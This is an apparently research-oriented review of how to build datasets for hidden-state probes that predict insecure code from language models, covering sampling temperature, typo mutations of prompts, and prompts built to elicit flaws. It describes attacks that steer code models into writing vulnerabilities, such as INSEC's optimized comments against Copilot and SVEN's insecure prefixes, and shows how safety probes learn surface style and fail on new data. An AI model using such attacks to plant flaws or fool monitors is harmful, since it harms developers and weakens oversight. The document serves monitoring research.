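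The size of the increase is also suspicious. At T = 0, CodeGen2 16B failed on 64% of the prompts. If each failure came from a choice between one insecure and one secure option, at most half of the samples for those prompts would be secure at T = 1, and the expected overall rate would be at most 68%. Reaching 80% would require either several secure options that are together likelier than the insecure one, or many T = 0 failures of another kind, such as code that didn't compile. Lee and colleagues say the effect remains after they control for compilation. However, their six rates for this model average 62%, while they give 67% for what should be the same 486 programs. The direction of the effect is plausible for models that prefer insecure code, but its size deserves little weight.

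*CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested six unmodified models on CWEval and scored them on whether at least one of ten attempts was both working and secure. Every model did best at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 and worst at 1.0. Variety helps on this measure, because ten different attempts are more likely to include a good one than ten near-copies.

*LLMSecCode* (Rydén, Schiller et al., 2024) reports the effect of temperature on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's answers to ordinary programming problems, in a test that did not measure security. As the temperature rose from 0.32 to 0.8, the model's success rate fell from 78.7% to 73.8% on one attempt but rose from 87.8% to 90.9% within ten attempts.

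Broken code can also make a model look safer. If a study reports insecure programs as a share of all output, breaking more programs lowers the rate. *StarCoder* (2023) suggests that the slightly low rate of insecure code from InCoder-6B, an older model, may be due to its producing fewer valid programs.

In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by excluding broken code before they compute the vulnerability rate. They varied the temperature for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B and had three language models judge the programs by majority vote. Temperature changed the vulnerability rates, but vaguer prompts still tended to produce vulnerable code more often. Sternfeld and colleagues likewise found that small changes to a prompt still affected security when they repeated their experiment at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 0. Both results concern the effect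 of prompts at a given temperature, so they don't show whether raising the temperature makes insecure code more or less common.

A better test would label function and security separately at each temperature. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) use this design in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, with 36,000 programs from three models at six temperatures. They run functional tests and attacks on every program, and call a program secure only if it works and no attack succeeds. Anyone reusing this data to train a probe would still need to separate the insecure programs from the broken ones.

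These studies list only temperatures between 0 and 1, so they provide no evidence about T = 1.5 or T = 2, where the gains predicted in the worked example are largest.

### What a higher temperature does to the dataset

In Huang and colleagues' results, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8 increased the yield of working but insecure programs by about half, from 5.9 to 8.7 per hundred. Drawing half as many samples again at 0.1 would have produced nearly as many such programs, and sampling takes little compute. Raising the temperature is more useful when a flaw almost never appears at the lower setting. A choice with a probability of 2% at T = 1 has a probability of 0.04% at T = 0.5, so going from 0.5 to 1 makes the flaw about 50 times as common. Going from 1 to 2 makes it only about six times as common and distorts the text far more.

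A higher temperature also makes answers to the same prompt differ more. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a method that detects errors by checking whether sampled programs behave differently. The method detected more errors as the temperature rose. More variety should also produce both secure and insecure answers for more tasks, though the method measures correctness, not security.

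Raising the temperature can also break more programs, because errors accumulate over a program. If each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking the code, 26% of 300-token programs will be broken. If a higher temperature triples that chance, 59% will be. How quickly this happens depends on the model and the task. *DecoRTL* (2025) tested CodeLlama 7B on hardware design code and found that the model's pass rate barely changed, from 18.5% at T = 0.5 to 19.2% at T = 0.9. Adjusting the temperature token by token, according to the syntax, raised it to 25.6%. A researcher could use a similar method to keep the temperature low for punctuation and keywords while raising it for the choice of function, but would still need to treat the secure and insecure classes the same way.

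Even programs that work look different at higher temperatures. Lee and colleagues found that the ratio of distinct words to all words rose from 0.42 at T = 0 to 0.67 at T = 1. The models' use of secure library calls that are rare in training data also rose, from 12.4% to 28.7%. Raising the temperature brings in rare insecure calls too. Some of the resulting flaws will be ones the model would seldom produce in normal use, and a probe trained on them may not transfer to the model's usual mistakes.

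Insecure code that comes from an unlikely draw is also poor data for finding a signal that predicts it. If the model assigns the insecure token a 2% probability and the sampler picks it at T = 2, the hidden state just before that token still reflects a strong preference for the secure one.

### When a probe detects improbable text

Temperature can change the probe's input only by changing which tokens end up in the text. The model computes a hidden state and turns it into logits, and the software then divides the logits by the temperature T and draws a token. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt is therefore the same at every temperature. Similarly, when the model is run again on a finished program, the hidden states are the same whether that program was sampled at T = 2 or T = 0.5.

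This is still enough to ruin a dataset. Suppose a researcher takes secure programs from T = 1 and insecure ones from T = 2. Each program contains 50 independent choices like the one above, with a 98% option and a 2% option, and only one of them concerns security. The programs contain an average of one unlikely token at T = 1 and about six at T = 2. Counting unlikely tokens would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.98, even if the researcher had ignored the security labels when choosing programs.

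Nobody seems to have tested directly how much of this a linear probe picks up from hidden states. A text's probability can, however, reveal something about its origin. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) reports that log-probability alone separated machine-written from human C++ with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.72, depending on which model wrote the code. A model's hidden states probably contain related information, since the model uses them to compute the probabilities. Human-written pairs have a similar problem, because a probe trained on them can learn to detect lines that are unlikely under the model instead of lines that are insecure.

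### Controls for temperature

The most important control is to sample both classes at the same temperature, ideally from the same batch of completions. In the example, secure and insecure programs would then each contain about six unlikely tokens. If the flaw itself is an unlikely choice, a smaller difference would remain, because every insecure program contains at least that one unlikely token.

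To reduce the remaining difference, the researcher can match programs on log-probability. The researcher runs every program back through the model, takes the log-probability of each token at T = 1, and averages over the program. Each insecure program is then paired with a secure program for the same prompt that has a similar average. The calculation has to use T = 1 for all programs, because probabilities rescaled by different temperatures are not comparable. It also helps to leave the flawed lines and the corresponding secure lines out of the average. Otherwise the matching will favour secure programs with unlikely tokens elsewhere, which offset the low probability of the flaw. After matching, log-probability alone should have an AUC near 0.5.

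Keeping only programs that pass functional tests removes syntax errors and most nonsense, but not strange variable names or unusual library calls in code that works. The filter must apply to both classes.

The researcher should also test the probe on secure and insecure programs sampled at a low temperature, from tasks outside the training set. Testing requires far fewer insecure examples than training. If the AUC is high on high-temperature programs but close to 0.5 on low-temperature ones, the probe has learned something specific to high-temperature text. A more direct check, which requires no insecure examples, is to run the probe on secure programs sampled at several temperatures. Its scores should not rise with the temperature.

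Tasks on which the model usually writes insecure code allow a sharper test of whether a probe detects the flaw or just improbable text, because on these tasks the secure program contains the unlikely choice. A probe that learned to detect improbable text on tasks where flaws are rare would tend to rank the secure programs as more likely to be flawed than the insecure ones, giving an AUC below 0.5. A probe that detects the flaw should still rank them correctly.

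## Small random changes to the prompt

All answers sampled from one prompt share the hidden state at its last token, so a probe on that state cannot tell the secure answers from the insecure ones. A tiny change to the prompt, such as a typo, changes that hidden state and sometimes also whether the answer is secure. Sternfeld and colleagues made such changes on a large scale and obtained secure and insecure answers to almost the same request, each with its own hidden state from before the model wrote anything. A probe can therefore be trained to test whether these hidden states predict the security of the answer within a single task.

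The insecure programs count as elicited examples because the researchers altered the prompt. But unlike a prompt written to cause flaws, a random typo contains no hint about security.

### Eighteen versions of every token

The experiment used CWEval prompts in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and three open models: CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B. Each altered prompt, or mutation, differs from the original in one token. One kind of mutation replaces one character with a random letter, another replaces three characters, and the third replaces the whole token with one of the ten tokens whose representations in the model are most similar to its own. Each token gets six mutations of each kind, 18 in all, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 1,800 altered versions. Across 108 tasks and three models, the total is roughly 730,000 programs.

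The models generated code at temperature 0, so that a different result would come from the mutation and not from chance. To check this, Sternfeld and colleagues generated three answers to every original prompt, and the test results agreed in all but 2 of 324 cases.

These models write plenty of insecure code without any mutations. On the original Python prompts, 76 to 88% of programs worked, but only 39 to 56% were also secure, so 32 to 44% worked and were insecure. At temperature 0, however, each prompt yields only one program and so one label. Mutating the prompt can produce a program with the other label for the same task.

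### What one wrong letter can do

One Python task asks for a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder and returns True if it succeeds. An attacker can build an archive with file names such as `../../etc/passwd`, which would place files outside that folder. This is path traversal (CWE-22). Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that checked where each file would go. When "otherwise," became "otherwiseV" in the sentence about the return value, the check disappeared. Shortened and with some variables renamed, the relevant lines are:

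```python
# original prompt
for member in tar.getmembers():
    target = os.path.join(dest_path, member.name)
    if not is_within(dest_path, target):
        raise Exception("Path Traversal")
tar.extractall(dest_path)

# prompt with "otherwiseV"
tar.extractall(dest_path)
```

With the altered prompt, the model also added two checks, one that the archive exists and one that the folder exists. The two programs therefore differ in more than the flaw, and a probe that uses the code tokens could tell them apart by the extra lines.

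Other effective mutations damaged words with a clearer link to security. One C++ task was to list the contents of a user-provided directory. Qwen3-Coder originally passed the directory to the `ls` program as a separate argument. After "path" became "LotY", it pasted the directory name into a shell command, which lets a user append their own commands. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the mutation removed a cue that the path was untrusted. Mutations can also make code more secure. In a Python task that involved building a web address from a user ID, damaging the words "user ID" led the same model to add a previously missing check on the ID's characters.

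Mutations did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. The harm increased over the first third of the prompt, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. At most positions only a few of the 18 mutations changed the result, so the exact replacement mattered. At a few positions nearly all of them changed it, often because the token belonged to a parameter name or a value in a worked example.

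The researchers counted a task as affected if at least ten mutations changed its result. This is a low threshold, about half a percent of the 1,800 to 2,600 mutations for a typical task. When they raised it to 50, fewer tasks showed changes in security without changes in function, which are the changes a security probe needs. Many Python tasks were affected, each by a small share of its mutations, while the few affected Go tasks changed under a larger share.

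A study of larger edits reached different conclusions about which parts of a prompt matter. *The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) removed one phrase at a time from 150 security-relevant prompts and checked the resulting programs with CodeQL. Most removals made little difference. Removals from the opening sentence carried the most risk for Java, while for Python the risk kept rising as the removals moved to later sentences. In some of the Python groups, every program was vulnerable.

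The removals may explain little of the Python pattern. Cicalese and colleagues pooled the programs from all prompts, and only long prompts have a sixth sentence to remove. If the few long prompts usually produce vulnerable Python anyway, removing a late sentence will seem to cause vulnerabilities even if it has no effect. Sternfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing every altered prompt with its own original.

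### The repeat at temperature 0.8

At temperature 0, a mutation can flip the result if the model was almost equally likely to write secure or insecure code. A typo might raise the probability of insecure code from 49% to 51%, which would change the most likely answer from secure to insecure.

To see whether mutations matter when the model samples, Sternfeld and colleagues repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.8, with ten completions of every original and altered prompt. They compared the number of passes using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the mutation had no effect, and corrected for the large number of comparisons. About as many tasks as before had at least ten mutations with a significant effect.

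This is good evidence that some mutations cause large shifts, since ten samples can detect only large ones. With ten samples each from the original and mutated prompts, a drop from ten passes to five gives p = 0.03 before the correction, and a drop from ten to six gives p = 0.09. A mutation that raised the rate of insecure code from 1% to 10% would almost always go unnoticed, although it would yield ten times as many insecure examples from the same number of samples.

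The repeat also suggests a better label for a forecast probe, which is the share of a prompt's ten completions that are insecure. This share estimates how often the prompt leads to insecure code, whereas one completion at temperature 0 gives the same label to a 51% tendency and a 99% tendency. The published probes use the temperature 0 labels.

### Probing the end of the prompt

For the second half of the study, Sternfeld and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each altered prompt and trained probes to predict whether the program would both work and be secure. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness, using 80% of the altered prompts for training and the other 20% for testing. Since the study counts different tasks for the same weakness separately, each probe was trained and tested only on versions of one task in one language.

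They chose the layer and the type of probe once per model, though the choice of layer mattered little. The best probe was linear for CodeLlama (layer 48 of 80) and DeepSeek-Coder (layer 25 of 62). For Qwen3-Coder it was a small neural network (layer 34 of 48), so that model's scores don't show that the information lies along a single direction.

They trained a probe only where at least 10% of the mutations flipped the label, because below that the rarer class was too small for stable training. The AUC averaged about 0.70 for each model but varied a good deal by weakness.

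| Weakness | Group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | Input handling | 0.857 |
| Command injection | Input handling | 0.830 |
| SQL injection | Input handling | 0.780 |
| Broken cryptography (AES) | Secure defaults | 0.761 |
| File permissions | Secure defaults | 0.728 |
| Predictable salt | Secure defaults | 0.698 |
| XPath injection | Input handling | 0.640 |
| Weak cryptography (DSA) | Secure defaults | 0.584 |
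| Mean of nine weaknesses | Input handling | 0.753 |
| Mean of nine weaknesses | Secure defaults | 0.674 |

For input-handling weaknesses, the secure program adds a check or a cleaning step between untrusted input and a sensitive operation. For secure-defaults weaknesses, the secure program usually differs from the insecure one in one setting, such as a longer key or a stronger algorithm. The input-handling weakness has the higher AUC in 68 of the 81 pairings of one weakness from each group (p = 0.009).

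That p-value is probably too low. Sternfeld and colleagues grouped the weaknesses by hand, and their description suggests they did this after seeing which ones scored high. A grouping chosen to fit the scores will separate them better than one fixed beforehand. Each weakness's score is also an average over whichever models and languages passed the 10% rule, so the two groups may differ in more than the kind of fix.

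### When the model settles a security choice

Sternfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to when the model chooses between secure and insecure code. A path check changes the shape of the whole function, so the model must choose before it starts writing, and the end of the prompt already reflects that choice. Using SHA-256 instead of MD5 changes only one word in a call, so the model can choose when it reaches that word. They explain two exceptions the same way. The AES task, whose fix takes several new statements, scores highest in its group, and the XPath task, whose fix only changes a query string, scores lowest in its group.

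Other work gives the idea some support. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), probes on prompts predicted features of the whole answer, including its length and number of reasoning steps. Whether the answer includes a check could be another such feature. But *ParaScopes* (2025) found that the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter model gave a look-ahead comparable to only 5 to 10 tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that their predictions draw mostly on recent computation. None of these studies tested security, so they don't show whether a model decides on a path check before writing its first line of code.

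The AUC at the end of the prompt may also be low because the model can use information from every earlier token, including the mutated one, when it chooses between MD5 and SHA-256. The mutation may therefore determine the choice even if the activations at the last prompt token, which the probe uses, contain little information about it. Random sampling can't explain the low AUC, because at temperature 0 the prompt determines the entire program.

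To test their explanation, Sternfeld and colleagues propose training probes on hidden states recorded while the model writes the code. If the explanation is right, the AUC for secure defaults should rise and the AUC for input handling should stay about the same.

The first half of this prediction is almost certain to come true. Immediately before the word MD5, the last layer's hidden state determines which word the model will pick, so a probe there should do well no matter when the model decided. The second half could fail for a reason unrelated to when the model decides, because a probe can detect the path check once it is in the text. It would be more informative to measure the AUC at each token, stopping before the flaw or its fix begins, to see how early each kind of weakness becomes predictable. Wendlinger and colleagues already measure a security direction at every token the model writes,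 but they don't compare the result with a probe at the end of the prompt.

### A target that mixes insecure and broken code

The probes predict whether a program is both working and secure, so broken programs count as failures along with insecure ones. On the original prompts, broken programs made up more than half of the failures for every model in every language except Python. For CodeLlama in C, they made up 94%.

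If the target groups broken programs with insecure ones, a probe can score above chance without any information about security. Suppose 1,000 mutations of a prompt produce 700 programs that work and are secure, 200 that are broken and 100 that work but are insecure. If a probe ranks broken programs above secure ones 70% of the time, but ranks working insecure programs above secure ones no better than chance, its AUC is 2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.50, or about 0.63.

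Sternfeld and colleagues also trained probes to predict only whether the program would work. These did about as well, with a mean AUC of 0.731 on input-handling tasks and 0.675 on secure-defaults tasks (p = 0.031). The explanation based on timing doesn't easily account for this difference. Whether a program works doesn't depend on the security fix, so the shape of the fix gives no direct reason for one group to score higher. A typo's effects may simply be easier to predict on the input-handling tasks.

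The scores for individual weaknesses support the same conclusion. Across the fifteen weaknesses scored on both targets, the two scores have a correlation of 0.80, so the weaknesses where the probe predicts "working and secure" well are mostly ones where it also predicts "working" well.

There is still slight evidence that the probes detect something specific to security. If they detected only broken code, they should do worse on the combined target, as in the example with 1,000 mutations. Over the fifteen shared weaknesses they do slightly better, with an average AUC of 0.71 against 0.69. The largest difference is for command injection, at 0.830 against 0.713. But the two averages may cover different models and languages, and a single probe's AUC is uncertain by about 0.05 if its test set contains 40 examples of the rarer class. It would be worth testing this directly by training a probe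 only on working programs.

### Testing on other versions of the same task

Unlike most probes, each of these covers a single task, so it cannot succeed by telling tasks apart. Di Cicco used one program per task and tested on entirely new tasks. Di Cicco's AUC of 0.881 measures how well a probe separates tasks the model can solve from tasks it cannot, while the 0.70 here measures how well a probe separates versions of one task. The higher number therefore doesn't mean that correctness is easier to predict than security.

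The disadvantage is that the test mutations closely resemble the training mutations. With a random 80/20 split, for each test mutation, about 14 of the 17 other mutations of the same token are in the training set. If nearly all mutations of some example value make the code insecure, the probe can classify them correctly just by detecting that this value is damaged.

The hidden state at the end of the prompt may well contain information about the mutation. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far a typo rotates hidden states in three models. At the typo, the rotation was 43 to 56 degrees. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. Ten tokens after the typo, it averaged 4.7 degrees in that model's last layer, compared with 34.6 degrees between two unrelated prompts. That is small, but Sternfeld and colleagues' probes are never applied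 to unrelated prompts. Within one task, the hidden states differ only in the traces the mutations leave.

Those traces could also reveal roughly where the typo is. A typo near the end leaves a stronger trace at the last token, and late typos did the least harm. A probe could therefore rank a prompt with a strong trace as safe without any information about security. A researcher could measure this artefact by testing how well the position and type of the mutation alone predict the label. Prompt length needs a similar control, since a typo can split one token into several.

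It is hard to predict how much near-copies will distort a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used data in which each example has a near-copy with the opposite label. A random split separated many of these pairs between training and test, and the probe's accuracy fell to 0.244, far below chance, because it gave test examples the labels of their near-copies. Keeping each pair together raised accuracy to 0.56. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) made the same correction, and its AUC changed by at most 0.003. Lbath and Amini lost only 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy when no project appeared in both training and evaluation, though their probe recognizes flaws in finished code.

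Near-copies in the mutation data could raise or lower the score. They raise it at tokens where all 18 mutations have the same effect, and may lower it at tokens where only one or two flip the label. Putting all mutations of a token on the same side of the split would show how much the near-copies matter, without requiring new programs.

A probe could pass that test and still fail on a different task. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, took correct programs, added one small bug to each, and used the pairs to find a direction for correctness. On one benchmark, the direction separated such pairs with high accuracy but did not work for ranking the ordinary candidate programs for the benchmark's tasks. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found that correctness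 probes transfer between tasks but often perform worse on the new task.

### Which prompts the 10% rule keeps

The 10% rule is reasonable, but it limits the results to prompts where small changes readily affect the outcome. Log injection, for example, has a score of 0.824 for predicting whether the code works but none for "working and secure". This is probably because models almost always write this code insecurely, as Santos de Moura and colleagues found, so mutations rarely produce a secure version. The rule probably also excludes many Python tasks, since only a small share of mutations tends to affect them.

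A developer who wants a warning before the model writes code would need it on all prompts, including those where the flaw is nearly certain. For such prompts, a probe that compares different tasks may be more useful, even if it mostly learns which requests are dangerous.

### A probe for security on unseen tasks

A researcher could run a stricter experiment on the mutation data. They would first discard every program that fails its functional tests, then label the rest by whether they pass their security tests. Each task, including its versions in different languages, would go entirely into either the training set or the test set. The researcher would train one probe per model on all the training tasks and compute its AUC separately within each test task.

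An AUC clearly above 0.5 would show that a probe can predict security from the end of the prompt without relying on broken code or the details of one task. Even if it were lower than the present 0.70, it would be much stronger evidence. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the current probes rely on broken code or on facts about particular prompts. Comparing the two kinds of weakness in this way would also test the timing explanation more fairly. Even a clear success would not be evidence of intent, because a model that omits a check after a typo has presumably overlooked it.

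Scoring within each task is essential here because insecurity depends heavily on the task. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) studied 63,684 programs from 12 models and found that the task explains 57% of the variation in whether a working program is insecure, while the model explains 6%.

The main obstacle is the number of usable tasks. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 86% of the working but insecure programs came from sets of answers to the same prompt in which every working answer was insecure. Mutations may produce a mix of secure and insecure answers for some of these tasks, but changes that affect security and leave function intact are rarer, and CWEval supplied only 108 tasks per model. A mutation experiment could instead use the 899 tasks that Rahman and colleagues assembled, which have security tests that run the code.

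## Prompts designed to produce insecure code

Random typos rarely help on tasks where a model always writes the same kind of answer. For those tasks, a researcher can instead design the prompt to produce security flaws. Such prompts are most needed for the strongest models. Rahman and colleagues found that 24 to 60% of working programs were insecure for 11 open models on 899 tasks, but only 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of 80 tasks.

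Prompts designed to produce insecure code range from underspecified requests to explicit instructions to write a vulnerability. More explicit requests make it easier to predict a program's class from the prompt alone, and they don't always produce more flaws.

### Vague and risky requests

The mildest method is to describe the task badly. Wang and colleagues, whose temperature results are discussed earlier, wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks. The versions range from L0, which reads like an expert engineer's specification, to L3, which reads like a novice's request, with few details and some contradictions. All four are about equally long, and none mentions security or suggests how to write the code. The table shows how often ten models' working programs were insecure, for four of the study's eight groups of weaknesses.

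| Weakness group | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of exceptional conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |

Across all eight groups, the average rises from 18.6% at L0 to 33.8% at L3. Rewording the prompts within a level changed every figure by less than six percentage points, so the increase doesn't depend on particular words.

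Some of the increase probably follows from how the study defines its levels. The L2 prompts leave out details such as parameter validation and error handling. If a prompt doesn't mention errors or say who may see a record, the model will handle fewer errors and can't enforce the access rule. Injection flaws did not become more common, so vague prompts would not help someone collect SQL injection examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the most direct way to write such code, by joining strings, is insecure, and that a detailed prompt can lead the model straight to it.

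*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of risky request. Some are ambiguous, such as asking for a login API without saying that passwords need protection. Some omit the setting, such as asking for a file upload service without saying who can reach it. In the third kind, the user wants something that conflicts with good practice, such as turning off certificate checks for convenience. The benchmark has 2,700 prompts, with 50 pairs for each kind of request in each of nine languages. One prompt in each pair creates the risk, and the other adds security guidance.

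Ma and colleagues drew five samples per prompt from each of eight models at a temperature of 1. Experts labelled the programs with help from static analysers and GPT-5. Every model wrote insecure code more than 56% of the time when given the risky prompts. The rate was 66% for ambiguous requests and 52% for conflicting ones, although the conflicting ones come closest to asking for a flaw. The researchers suggest that an explicit trade-off may make models more cautious. They don't describe any functional tests, so some of the insecure programs may also be broken.

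An insecure answer to a prompt and a secure answer to the same prompt with security guidance added don't form a matched pair, because the prompts differ. Lining up the samples one by one doesn't help either. For conflicting requests, 19% of the lined-up samples went from secure to insecure when the guidance was added, and Ma and colleagues count these as regressions. But 48% of answers were secure without guidance and about 40% were insecure with it, so chance alone would produce 0.48 × 0.40, or 19%, if every prompt had these rates.

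### Tasks built around a weakness

Many ordinary coding tasks give a model no chance to make a particular mistake. For example, a program that never produces a web page can't have a cross-site scripting flaw. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 0.7% of the instructions in a standard training set led a model to write code that a static analyser flagged, so it changed the tasks and let the model make its own mistakes.

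Xu and colleagues ask a general-purpose model which programming situations tend to produce a given weakness in a given language. They then have the same model rewrite an ordinary task to fit one of these situations. For example, a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a string becomes a web application that displays this character along with the user's original input. If a model writes this application without escaping the input, the code has a cross-site scripting flaw. The rewriting prompt tells the model not to describe the weakness or ask for unsafe code. To get varied tasks, they generate 10,000 for each weakness, group similar ones and keep 2,000. This costs about $5 per weakness.

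The new tasks produced an average of 308.75 flagged programs for each combination of language and weakness, about 26 times the original tasks' average of 11.90. If both counts are out of 2,000 tasks, the flagged share rose from 0.6% to about 15%.

Xu and colleagues wanted to train models to write safer code, so they collected three kinds of program from the same model: normal code for the ordinary task, vulnerable code for the rewritten task, and a repaired version of the vulnerable code. These make awkward classes for a probe because they differ in more than security. Normal and vulnerable code answer different tasks, so a probe could succeed by separating command-line programs from web applications. Vulnerable and repaired code share a task, but the model wrote the repair from a prompt that contained the flawed code, the analyser's report and the name of the weakness. Unlike a first attempt,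 the repair may contain signs of editing, such as an extra helper function or a comment about the fix.

A better option for a probe is to sample each rewritten task several times and compare the insecure answers with the secure ones. Xu and colleagues decided against this because an answer that the analyser doesn't flag may just leave out the dangerous part. In their example, the task is to list the files in a directory the user names, but one answer always lists the same example directory. The analyser finds no injection flaw in that answer, but the program doesn't do the task. Functional tests would catch this, so the rewritten tasks should be a good source of matched pairs if such tests are added. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the researcher wants a flaw. In this respect the tasks resemble those in CWEval, which Peng and colleagues also wrote around particular weaknesses.

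### Prompts found by search

A researcher can also search automatically for prompts that lead to insecure code. CodeLMSec, a benchmark of 280 prompts, was built this way. *PurpCode* (2025) reports CodeLMSec results for several models, using CodeQL to label the code. The share of insecure code was 32% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 36% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 42% for DeepSeek's R1. Two Qwen3 models had rates of 22% and 23%, but they had a system prompt that stressed safety, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the others. The true rates are probably higher for all of these models because CodeQL misses many flaws.

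Other methods search for a short addition that works across many tasks. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (2024) describes INSEC, which places an optimized comment above the line the model is about to complete. The search repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidate comments and keeps those that most often lead to insecure code. It needs only the model's output, so it also worked on OpenAI's service and GitHub Copilot. The resulting code is often insecure and usually still works, which a probe dataset requires.

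SVEN, the system in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), uses a prefix made of vectors instead of words. Each vector has the same shape as a hidden state, and training adjusts the vectors but not the model. One prefix makes the model more likely to write secure code, and another insecure code. Vectors can take values that no word has, so they can influence the model in ways that text can't. In the paper's illustration, the model has a 60% chance of writing secure code without a prefix, and the insecure prefix lowers that chance.

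Both additions are easy for a probe to detect. INSEC's comment stands in front of the completion, and SVEN's vectors influence the hidden state of every later token. If the secure programs come without the comment, or with the other prefix, a probe can identify the class before the model has written any code. (Triggers that a researcher trains into a model cause the same problem.)

### Asking for the flaw

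The most direct method is to tell the model to write insecure code. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* added an instruction that names the weakness and tells the model, for example, to skip input validation. Besides the same-prompt pairs described earlier, this gave 5,082 pairs, each with a secure answer to the ordinary prompt and an insecure answer to the altered one.

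The researchers had the fewest extra pairs where they most needed them, with 467 for code injection and 322 for unsafe data loading, each in addition to 400 same-prompt pairs. The paper doesn't report how often the model followed the instruction, and the rate can't be inferred from these counts because they also depend on how pairs were formed and duplicates removed.

*CIPHER* (2026) tested seven models on cryptographic code, with 150 prompts in each of three framings. The share of answers with at least one vulnerability was 76.9% for the insecure framing, 74.2% for the neutral one and 71.7% for the secure one. The insecure framing added only 2.7 points to the neutral rate, which was already high. Asking for insecure code may have a larger effect on tasks where the model usually writes secure code, but safety-trained models sometimes refuse.

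In the blog post *A steering vector for SQL injection vulnerabilities in Phi 1*, the example of a vulnerable prompt contains a flawed database query under a comment labeling it insecure. This is followed by an instruction to complete an insecure function, whose name also includes the word "insecure". The post uses such prompts to study which layers affect the model's choice, but a probe trained on the same contexts could succeed by detecting that word.

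### When the prompt gives away the label

How much the prompts contaminate a dataset depends on how the researcher selects programs. If the insecure programs come only from the insecure framing and the secure programs only from the secure framing, a probe can reach an AUC of 1 by detecting the framing, even if it learns nothing about code. If the researcher instead keeps all the programs from all three framings and labels each one by its content, the framing alone gives an AUC of about 0.53 at *CIPHER*'s rates, which is close to chance.

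Harmful requests are easy to detect in a model's hidden states. Liu, He and colleagues separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with up to 99% accuracy before the model had generated anything, and the difference persisted even when the model complied. A probe trained on code that follows a harmful request could detect the request at any token, because each token's hidden state can include information from the prompt.

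There is also evidence that a prompt's effect on hidden states has little to do with the security of the code. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* measured what happens when a prompt includes advice on avoiding a weakness. For each weakness, the researchers examined the attention head (a component that brings in information from other tokens) with the most influence on the model's preference for secure code. The advice moved the head's output by about 0.13 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.02 for ordinary variation between prompts. But this movement was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates secure from insecure code, with a cosine similarity below 0.02, even though the researchers counted only cases where the advice had fixed the flaw. An instruction to write insecure code might well have a similar effect. A probe trained on classes with different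 prompts could then learn a strong direction unrelated to vulnerabilities.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that seemed to have learned to detect malicious requests in *False Sense of Security*. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on held-out prompts from the collections used in training. A simple classifier that counts words and short word sequences was right 84 to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. The probes recognized between 0 and 43% of the malicious prompts in two new collections.

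To find out what the probes detected, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these harmless prompts and flagged the rest as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 83 and nearly 100%. Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

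When the researchers asked the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time. The probes had instead learned to separate the training data by style, which was easier because the malicious and harmless prompts came from collections written in different styles. A code dataset has the same weakness if its insecure programs come from one prompt template and its secure programs from another.

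### What separation in the first layers means

The layer at which a probe succeeds can reveal this problem. At layer 0, before the model has processed the text, each token's vector comes from a fixed table. In most current models, this vector is the same wherever the token appears. If e(x) is the vector for token x, a linear probe on the average over T tokens computes

score = b + (1/T) × Σ w·e(x_t)

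At layer 0, each word in the vocabulary adds a fixed amount, w·e(x), to the probe's score, so the probe is a weighted word count. It can't use word order, so it can't tell whether a check comes before or after a dangerous call. If secure and insecure contexts are perfectly separable at this layer, the two sets must contain different words, as expected when only one set contains an instruction or the word "insecure". In *False Sense of Security*, probes on the first layer reached 94 to 98% accuracy on familiar data.

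*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) summarizes a study, *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, which found that models often correctly explain a vulnerability in code they have just written when asked about it. Sandoval concludes that the model encodes the risky pattern in its early layers, but that this signal has no effect until the last layer, where the pressure to produce fluent, well-formatted code outweighs it.

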